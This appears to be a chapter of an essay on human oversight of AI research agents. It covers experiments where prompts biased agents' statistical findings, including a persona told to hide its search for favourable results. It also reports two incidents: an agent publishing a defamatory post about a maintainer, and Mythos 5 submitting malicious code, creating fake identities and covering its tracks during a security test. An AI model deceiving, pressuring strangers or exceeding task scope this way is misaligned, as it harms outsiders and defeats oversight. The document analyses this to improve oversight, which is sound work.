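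*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that human oversight needs testing like any other check. It criticises projects that cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy. A colleague's review would address the run author's blind spots better than asking the author to approve more steps, though a colleague from the same field may well share some of them.

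Still, people can often see from the results that their own plan isn't working. In the search for neural network designs, the overseers noticed that progress had stalled and changed the brief to favour new structures over small adjustments. They had to look at the results while there was still time to change the plan, but they didn't have to approve individual steps. A correction can also bring its own bias, as happened in the same programme. The five example directions that the agent went on to adapt came from a later attempt to make its ideas more original.

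## Experiments in which the prompt changed the finding

Two large-scale studies from 2026 gave many agents the same data and question and varied only the instructions. In both studies, different instructions led to different conclusions. In one, a paragraph describing the agent's beliefs was enough to change them. In the other, stated beliefs made little difference, and the large shifts came from telling the agent to find support for a hypothesis.

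### Researcher degrees of freedom

A prompt can have this effect because a dataset and a question rarely determine a single correct analysis. The analyst must decide what to measure, whom to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and each decision often has several defensible answers. Methodologists call this freedom *researcher degrees of freedom*, and they call one complete set of choices a *specification*. The freedom can cause problems even when nobody cheats. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher may run only one analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.

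Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents independently analyse ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the American stock market. When asked how fast trading volume had grown, some agents measured it in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers. The middle half of all the answers spanned more than ten percentage points of growth a year, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned a quarter of a percentage point or less. Neither measure is wrong, though volume in dollars also rises when the fund's price does.

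Human researchers disagree in the same way. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give one dataset and one question to many independent teams and compare the answers. In the best-known example, 29 teams tested whether soccer players with darker skin received more red cards. Bertran and colleagues recount that 20 teams found significant evidence of racial bias and nine did not. Such studies are rare because they take so much work; one in finance involved 164 teams and about 27 person-years of labour.

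Researchers' own politics may explain some of the disagreement. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used a study in which 158 researchers in 71 teams said whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws, then tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams reported 1,253 statistical models. The average estimated effect was slightly positive for pro-immigration teams (0.014) and slightly negative for anti-immigration teams (−0.019). After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a larger difference and traced about two-thirds of it to combinations of five choices, such as how to measure immigration. But only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the organisers had no record of the analyses that teams tried and dropped.

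Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once those teams are included. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". Borjas and Breznau had run 883 specifications and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Each pair found its own conclusion robust using the same data, so running many specifications doesn't settle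 a dispute if people can still disagree about which ones to include.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Experiments with agents avoid two of the problems with the human evidence, because the experimenter can assign beliefs instead of comparing people who already differ in many ways, and can keep every discarded analysis. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, whose drifting agents were discussed earlier, the agents answered four questions on which human researchers disagree. One was the human study's question about immigration and support for the welfare state. The others concerned the health effects of coffee, the influence of social media on teenagers' mental health, and a possible link between body mass index and the balance of two groups of gut bacteria.

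For each of the four questions, the experimenters wrote two opposing personas and gave each one to 20 agents, for a total of 160 runs. All the agents used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and then chose one as its main finding.

Miao and colleagues describe the personas as stating only a belief, because they included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and no request for a particular result. That description seems to slightly understate how much encouragement the agent received. The immigration personas also included instructions to approach empirical analysis from the agent's perspective and to "trust your own judgment about which findings are most credible and important". Each round then began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question." A researcher who mentions a hunch in passing gives an agent much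 less encouragement.

On immigration, the two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020 in the direction of the agents' personas. They were two percentage points apart on how much welfare support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The same pattern appeared on the other questions. Pro-coffee agents reported more favourable effects of coffee than anti-coffee agents, and agents that believed in the effects of social media or gut bacteria reported larger effects than sceptical ones.

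The 72% deserves some caution for reasons beyond the dispute over the human result. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, which is different from wanting tougher immigration laws. The units may not match either. Miao and colleagues interpret the human estimates as percentage points, while Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, treat estimates from the same human study as measured in standard deviations. One human team's estimate was −0.35. In percentage points, that would mean each extra immigrant per hundred residents cuts support for welfare by 35 points, which is hard to believe. None of this affects the gap between the agents, which is the more important result.

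The agents' conclusions also looked more certain than those of the human teams. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if its z-statistic is above about 2 or below about -2. The average z-statistics of the two sides were 5.7 apart among agents and 0.6 apart among human teams. A reader of one agent's report would have had little reason to suspect that an agent with a different persona could report a confident result in the other direction.

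In another test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which should break any real link with attitudes to welfare. The opposing personas still produced a gap of 0.008, so some of the bias can arise without any real pattern in the data. The gap was larger with the real data, perhaps because real patterns pointing in different directions give an agent more to choose from. The persona gap also persisted when Codex replaced Claude Code, and when every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

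#### How the gap grew

The timing of the gap bears most directly on unattended runs. On all four questions, the gap was almost absent in the first round, grew over the later rounds, and grew again when the agent chose what to report. Miao and colleagues separated the growth during exploration from the effect of the final choice by comparing the average of all ten models in each round with the models the agents finally chose. Exploration and the final choice both contributed substantially on every question.

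The logs show how exploration produced a gap. For example, measuring immigration by yearly arrivals tended to give positive results, and the odds that an agent would use this measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. In general, the more often a choice led to positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it. Although 71% of the specifications gave negative estimates, that still left more than a thousand positive ones for an agent to find.

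No group in the experiment had a person approving the steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval would have stopped the drift. To find out, someone would need to repeat it with people approving the steps in some runs, ideally both people who share the agent's assigned belief and people who don't.

The final choice is a more promising place for a person to intervene because it is one decision instead of a hundred. A researcher could set the rule for choosing the main result before seeing any estimates. This would not prevent the drift during exploration, but readers could see it if the researcher also published all 100 models.

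#### What the reviewers could see

In the reviews described in the previous section, the AI reviewer passed 86% of the reported analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The reported gaps include only analyses that passed the AI review, so obvious mistakes can't explain the gaps. Analyses from the two opposing sides also passed at similar rates.

The human figure is a little less certain than it looks. Individual reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and they agreed with each other only modestly. The AI reviewer reached the same verdict as the human majority in 28 of the 40 cases. Still, the reviewers probably did their job well enough. They were asked whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and were told that choosing a different reasonable measure was not a mistake. The bias was in how the agent had picked the analysis, which they were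 not asked to judge.

### Agents told to find support

Bertran and colleagues did a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs, four models and five personas. They used three datasets: the soccer data, data from a trial of whether AI tools change how long programmers take to finish tasks, and American election surveys, which the agents used to test a hypothesis about television news and political views. Each agent analysed its dataset once, with a limit of one hour and 250 messages, and had to say whether the data supported the hypothesis. The experimenters fixed the quantity to estimate in advance so that agents could not disagree merely because they had measured different things.

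One persona was neutral, a sceptical one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and an enthusiastic one was convinced that it was true but had to stick to sound practice. The last two sought confirmation and consisted mostly of instructions to search exhaustively for specifications that favoured the hypothesis, use one-sided tests and present the most supportive defensible result as the main one. The stronger version also told the agent not to mention this in its report, and ended its demand for favourable evidence with "I DONT CARE HOW."

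The agents largely complied with their prompts. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic personas was modest by comparison, and their p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, were much like those of neutral agents. In these experiments, telling the agent what to do affected the results much more than telling it what to believe.

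A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed. Bertran and colleagues added this check because some agents in early trials had invented results, and others had recited the published soccer findings from memory without analysing the data. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the three milder personas, but 53% and 57% of runs with the two that sought confirmation. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

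The auditor caught many of the more aggressive analyses, which is encouraging for anyone who keeps complete logs. The result is hard to compare directly with the reviews in the other experiment, because these agents had instructions to search for favourable results, which probably left more obvious traces than a belief does. The auditor was also the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as one of the four analysts. That analyst had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%, which could reflect better work, the auditor's bias towards its own style, or both.

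### Why the results differ

Alizadeh and colleagues used data from the same immigration study as Miao and colleagues, but with newer models. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each for every version of the prompt. One version began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimates hardly changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes small enough to be due to chance.

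Another version of the prompt told the agent to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but the number of runs in which it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

| Study | How the agents worked | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for support |
|---|---|---|---|
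| Miao and colleagues | Ten compulsory rounds, with a reminder of the belief in each, then a choice of one result | Opposing personas produced different findings on all four questions | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | One analysis of a quantity fixed in advance | Modest | Support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 points higher than with the sceptical persona |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A written plan, then as many models as the agent wanted | No detectable change | Support up from 10% to 90% for Claude Code, and from 15% to 25% for Codex |

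Beliefs probably mattered so much more in the first study mainly because its agents worked over repeated rounds. They showed almost no gap in the first round, which fits the small effect of belief that Bertran and colleagues found in single analyses. The comparison is imperfect because the first-round figure is an average of ten models, and an agent that had to pick one of them might already have shown some bias. But it suggests that beliefs affect findings gradually, through many small decisions about what to try next and which results to doubt.

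The reminders and the wording may have helped too. The enthusiastic agents were told to follow sound practice, which is different from being told to trust their own judgment about which findings are credible. Fixing the quantity in advance seems less important, because the gap remained when Miao and colleagues also fixed it. Part of the contrast arises because Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should produce a smaller difference. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged over every model an agent ran, which would hide any bias in the agent's choice of a preferred model.

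Nobody has varied the number of rounds while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, short tests of a persona could understate its effect in long runs. An ordinary research agent works for many steps under the same system prompt, which is closer to the ten rounds than to a single analysis, although it would not usually get such pointed reminders.

The results from Claude Code also show that an agent's conclusion doesn't always match its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues checked whether each run's plan set a rule in advance for what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the prompt for supportive results, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support. With the neutral prompt, only 2 of the 9 runs without a rule did. A written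 rule therefore looks like a sensible precaution, but the lack of one can't fully explain the prompt's effect. Codex mostly ignored the request for support, even though only three of its plans under that prompt, and none under the neutral prompt, had an explicit section setting out a rule.

### The m-value

Reviewing a single analysis can't reveal how the researcher chose it, so Miao and colleagues propose comparing it with the other analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, measures how often a different reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result this extreme. A p-value instead measures how often the same analysis would give a result this extreme on new data if there were no effect.

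Let t₀ be the reported result and D the data. Let A be an analysis drawn at random from Π, a collection of analyses without major errors, and let T(D, A) be the result that it gives. The m-value is:

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

The formula doubles the smaller tail, because a result can be unusually high or low. If a paper reports a z-statistic of 2.5, and 30 of 1,000 reasonable analyses give 2.5 or more, the smaller tail is 3% and the m-value is 0.06. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the same collection, about 5% of papers would have an m-value below 0.05.

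Miao and colleagues build the collection with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, a language model wrote a pro-immigration, an anti-immigration and a neutral persona, and 20 agents ran with each. Opposing beliefs lead agents to try analyses that a neutral agent might never try. The procedure counts every model the agents fitted, including those they chose not to report. The 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the quality checks and AI review. At about $1.68 a run, the whole collection cost around $100, and researchers can use it to check every published claim about that question in those data.

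The middle 95% of these analyses had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so reasonable analyses of the same data could give a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one paper's confidence interval would have greatly underestimated how uncertain the answer was.

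A result can have a tiny p-value and still be unusual among the possible analyses, as indicated by a low m-value. One human team's z-statistic was −12.2, far beyond what chance in the data would produce, but its m-value was 0.03. Of the 897 human analyses from teams that leaned one way or the other, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if analyses were chosen at random. Among the statistically significant analyses in that group, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

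Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. Another plausible explanation is that the agents' analyses covered too narrow a range of methods, which would make ordinary human analyses look extreme. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used, and Gao and Xiao found that their own agents explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers do.

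#### Dependence on the reference collection

An m-value is only meaningful relative to a stated collection of analyses, and the choice of personas affects that collection. In the example above, suppose that half of the 1,000 analyses came from agents prompted to believe the claim and half from agents prompted to doubt it. Of the 30 analyses that gave 2.5 or more, 25 came from believers and 5 from sceptics. With both groups, the m-value is 0.06. With only the believers' analyses, the tail would be 25 out of 500 and the m-value would be 0.10. With only the sceptics', it would be 0.02. Someone who wanted a claim to look typical could therefore choose agents that were likely to agree with it.

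The choice of model and harness seems to matter less, at least on this question. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with Codex, and the two versions agreed on whether a human result fell below 0.05 in 93% of cases. However, this test did not vary the mix of personas. The 4,392 analyses are also less informative than their number suggests, because models from the same run tend to resemble each other. Miao and colleagues allow for this by treating whole runs as the unit when they calculate uncertainty. Exact replication will remain difficult as companies update their models.

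Even a perfect m-value would not show whether a claim is true. Borjas and Breznau point out that, among their human teams, an unconventional analysis may be closer to the truth than the usual ones. Agents can also agree for bad reasons. When Gao and Xiao's agents revised their work after written AI reviews, the spread in their answers hardly changed. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread collapsed, largely because they copied those reports.

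Gao and Xiao have one agent list the reasonable options for each decision in a published paper, which avoids the need to choose personas. A second agent removes invalid options before anyone has seen an estimate, a third runs all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied this to ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The published results mostly kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. Five of the papers included explicit assurances that a result was robust, which their own data did not support.

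*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a similar process for 324 papers. The agents that rebuild and review the data are not allowed to estimate the effect under study, so they can't adjust the data to get a preferred answer. This approach still depends on an agent's judgment about which options are valid, but a critic can object to a particular item on the list of options, which is easier than objecting to the unexplained habits of 60 agents.

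### Cheap selection and visible logs

Selective analysis used to take a researcher days or weeks. An agent can now fit 100 models and write up the most appealing one in about 15 minutes, and at $1.68 a run, 50 complete attempts would cost $84. The researcher wouldn't need a biased prompt, because agents given neutral prompts disagree enough that someone could run them repeatedly and publish the most appealing answer.

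An agent can leave a record that human researchers rarely do. Borjas and Breznau could only speculate about what their teams had tried and abandoned, whereas Miao and colleagues could trace the bias round by round in their agents' logs. They also built a statistical model that could predict fairly well, from a description of a specification's choices, whether it would give a positive or negative effect. Given one analysis of each kind, the model would rank the positive one higher about 92% of the time. An auditor could use such a model to spot a paper whose choices all happened to favour its conclusion. But logs only help if researchers keep and share them, including those from the runs they decided not to use.

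Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the exact prompts behind an AI-generated analysis, "on par with code and data". This seems right, since a prompt can change a conclusion as much as a choice of statistical method can, and publishing it takes almost no effort. The finance project already publishes all its prompts and scripts. A sceptical reader who has the prompt could replace the belief stated in it with the opposite belief and check whether the finding still holds.

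Publishing the prompt would expose an instruction to find support, even if the agent's own report concealed it, as the strongest persona demanded. But the prompt alone would not show that the published run was the best of 50, or include any encouragement the user gave partway through the conversation. A useful disclosure should therefore also include the model and harness, the number of runs, the rule for choosing between them and the complete logs, including the user's messages.

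Researchers can also reduce the prompt's influence by describing their methods precisely. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original answer. The team's unstated choices made little difference in that case, and a similar test could show other researchers which of their own unstated choices matter.

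## Two incidents in which configuration mattered

Real incidents can't isolate the effect of a single instruction the way an experiment can, but they show what an agent can do to people outside a project when nobody approves its actions. In 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to trick another maintainer into accepting malicious code. Neither was a typical research agent, since MJ Rathbun was contributing to scientific software and the Mythos agent was taking a security test. But both worked through many steps toward a goal set in advance, with permissions that somebody had chosen.

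### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, the AI agent MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him, wrote a 1,100-word attack, published it on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. The attack included invented facts, and Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change.

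Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code contributions, to limit the work that falls on its volunteers. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken, because the task was meant to teach a newcomer how to contribute. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted it from a human either.

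The attack did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

### The operator's account

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". They had set up MJ Rathbun in OpenClaw to find and fix bugs in science-related software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not anyone the agent might write about.

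The operator also told the agent to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By their account, they neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it only that "you should act more professional". They left it running for six more days and did not explain why.

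The operator also published the agent's personality file, which is in plain English. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and encourages it to have strong opinions and push back against humans who try to intimidate it. One heading is "Don't stand down." Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to get past a model's safety training.

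The attack seems to fit this character, but the same file also tells the agent not to be "an asshole" and to prefer charm to cruelty. An agent that gave those lines more weight would have left Shambaugh alone. The operator did prohibit bad behaviour, but the prohibition was vague, and the file's encouragement to fight was much more detailed.

### Configuration drift

The operator could not say when some of the lines, including "Don't stand down" and one about championing free speech, had entered the file. OpenClaw's standard personality file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, so the agent may have written these lines itself. Such gradual change away from the configuration a person originally set is called configuration drift.

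Shambaugh thinks the operator probably supplied several lines and the agent added or edited others. Many lines resemble AI writing, while some have a human voice and spelling mistakes. One mistake, "1st ammendment", is in the free speech passage, whose origin the operator could not explain. This suggests that a person wrote at least part of the passage, and that the operator had forgotten or was playing down their role. The file also contains an instruction to tell the user about any changes, so if the agent did edit the file, it either ignored the instruction or sent a notice that the operator overlooked. A saved copy of each version would have settled who wrote what, and Shambaugh asked for the file's history while the operator was still unknown.

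In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this file matters. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and changed the personality file, the model or the operating rules while keeping the rest fixed. Agents with different personality files averaged from 9 to 261 words per post or comment, compared with 96 to 216 for agents with different models. An agent with an argumentative personality used 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, about three times as many as an agent with the default file.

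Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality had the largest effect, but their design partly guaranteed this. The prompt that started each session reminded the personality agents to follow their file, and the tersest agent had instructions to speak rarely. The study also tested only one agent per version, and word counts are weak evidence of whether an agent would attack someone. It does support the narrower point that a short text file can make an agent much more combative in public.

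Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own personality files, and they cite the MJ Rathbun case as documented evidence of drift. Shambaugh presents drift in that case only as a possibility. Removing the permission was still a sensible precaution, because it has almost no downside and the person who reads the file later can be sure that the agent didn't write it.

### Doubts about the agent's autonomy

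Nobody can verify the operator's story. The operator is anonymous, could have invented the personality file, and has released no logs of the messages they sent. Outsiders can see only the agent's blog and what it did on GitHub, the website where it submitted its code.

The public record makes a human impostor unlikely. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and writing also happened faster than a person could have managed. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which suggests that its operator did not want to cause trouble.

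It's much harder to rule out that a person sent one short message asking for the attack, because the operator could have contacted the agent at any time during those 59 hours. The agent wrote that its operator's advice not to waste time arguing came only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. He puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. Shambaugh was the target of the attack and these are his personal estimates, though he lists the evidence against his preferred explanation at some length.

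The lesson about oversight depends on which explanation is right. If the agent acted alone, a reviewer was missing. If the operator asked for the attack or saw it coming and let it happen, a person was already involved and wanted the harm, so requiring that person's approval for the post would not have prevented it.

### When a person could have stopped MJ Rathbun

If the agent did act alone, a person approving its actions would have had little reason to stop the original code change unless they knew matplotlib's rule, since the change was an ordinary attempt to make software faster. They would have had a clear reason to stop the blog post, because even a reader with no programming knowledge could see that it attacked a named person. A single requirement that someone approve new blog posts would have ensured that a person saw it before it was published.

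It is less certain that this operator would have refused. The agent had been bringing them comments, and they had told it to stop asking. They also left it running after they knew about the attack, although concern for Shambaugh would have been a good reason to shut it down. An approval step would have given the operator a chance to object, but they had shown little interest in doing so.

The model also contributed, because it wrote the post instead of refusing. Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. The operator switched between models from several companies, partly so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack, and without that information and the logs, nobody can replay the incident to test whether another model would have behaved better with the same file.

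### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The other incident is much better documented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. In July 2026 it was running a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

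UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, the Institute counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious run, the Mythos agent researched a project's maintainers, submitted malicious code and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

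The maintainer refused the code, and the Institute found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges, however, that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because a technical barrier prevented it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The Institute had deliberately given the agent internet access for downloading tools, so the agent did not break out of its test environment. The Institute had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure everything the model could do. Nobody had told the agent to stay away from real people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge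 without going beyond the intended scope.

These choices made the attack possible, as the Institute accepts, but they don't fully explain it. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the correct instructions for solving the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other six models in the same test did so in one of 79 runs, or about 1%. The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

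### The replays

The Institute could replay the incident with changes, which was impossible with MJ Rathbun. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, wanted to know whether the agent attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. In its reasoning, the agent had called the people it targeted "personas".

The researchers restarted the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The agent was then working from a summary of its earlier progress, as agents often do in long runs. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program imitated the internet so that nothing the agent did could reach anyone.

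Once about four of the clarifications were in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, either by preparing a further attack or by carrying one out. Anyone who had tested the agent by asking it what it was allowed to do would have been falsely reassured.

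The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The agent still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues call concerning, but it stopped in the other 22. Sixteen facts about the maintainer had made no difference to its behaviour, but this one direct order made a large difference. This suggests that the missing prohibition in the original configuration mattered, and that people who set up agents shouldn't expect the model to infer a prohibition from the facts. An order that fails 12% of the time is still far too unreliable when the possible result is an attack on a stranger. The order also named the exact action the agent was about to take, which is much easier to do after an incident than before one.

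The original summary is another example of an agent changing its own instructions. The model wrote the summary and used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so its mistake became part of the text that guided its next steps. This resembles the possible drift in MJ Rathbun's personality file, but it happened within a single run. The wording probably wasn't the main cause of the attacks, because they continued in the replays after Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones.

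### What the model contributed

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. Its most common argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was in fact 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, without access to details of the training, that it rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help them finish tasks.

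They also built 100 other simulated security challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not try this, practical obstacles were the main reason, such as being unable to create an account, whereas Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that stops only because of obstacles may well become more dangerous as it gets better at overcoming them.

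Anthropic's later models behaved much better, but it isn't clear why. They were also far more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they act as their developers intend, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, it concluded that its tools were returning made-up results.

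Together, the replays and the simulated challenges show that the choice of model made a large difference. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the Institute's other settings. All the replays had the filters switched off and a simulated internet available, so they can't show how much the filters would have helped. Cutting off the real internet would certainly have protected the maintainer, whatever the model was trying to do.

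### When a person could have stopped the Mythos agent

In the simulated challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues divided the path to an attack into five stages. Most of the models often investigated an outside target, and a person watching would have had little reason to object, since looking at a public project affects nobody. Effects on the outside world began at the stage where the agent created a fake identity. In the July incident, an approver should have stopped the run no later than the first fake account or the code submission, whichever came first, because a challenge about a simulated network did not require the agent to deceive a stranger on GitHub.

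A reviewer who relied on the agent's own explanation might have missed this, because the agent had reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably have accepted that kind of reasoning. But the challenge's designers knew they had not included a maintainer, so seeing the request would have been enough for them to catch the problem.

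The Institute had no system monitoring the evaluation itself, so the alert came from its general security monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The Institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs evaluations, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

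In both incidents, a maintainer of an open-source project did the review that the people running the agent had not done. Matplotlib's rule and the other project's code review kept the agents' code out, but neither could prevent an agent from publishing a blog post or creating fake accounts. Only the operator and the Institute could have stopped those actions in advance, and both had set up their agents to act without asking.

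## Is step-by-step approval becoming less common?

Step-by-step approval is becoming less common in coding agents, judging by their default settings and how users change them. There is less evidence about how often people intervene during a run, and surveys of businesses seem to show human oversight increasing.

Much of this conflict comes from measuring different things. Researchers can look at a product's default settings, the settings users choose, how often a person intervenes in a session, or the share of an agent's actions that involve a person. A fall in one need not mean a fall in another. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, its user may intervene less while watching just as closely. If users start giving agents longer tasks, the share of actions that anyone approves can fall even if people give as many approvals as before.

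### Product defaults

The clearest change is in Claude Code, which used to require step-by-step approval by default. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which an automated reviewer screens actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. In late October the company began extending the new default to most Claude apps on the same plans.

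The change came more slowly for large organisations. Enterprise customers, and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, at first had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic said in August that it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, but in its October update it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before making the change for their organisations.

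Someone who never changes the settings would therefore have approved each consequential action in July but would approve very few now. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action. These requests may be uncommon, since about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block.

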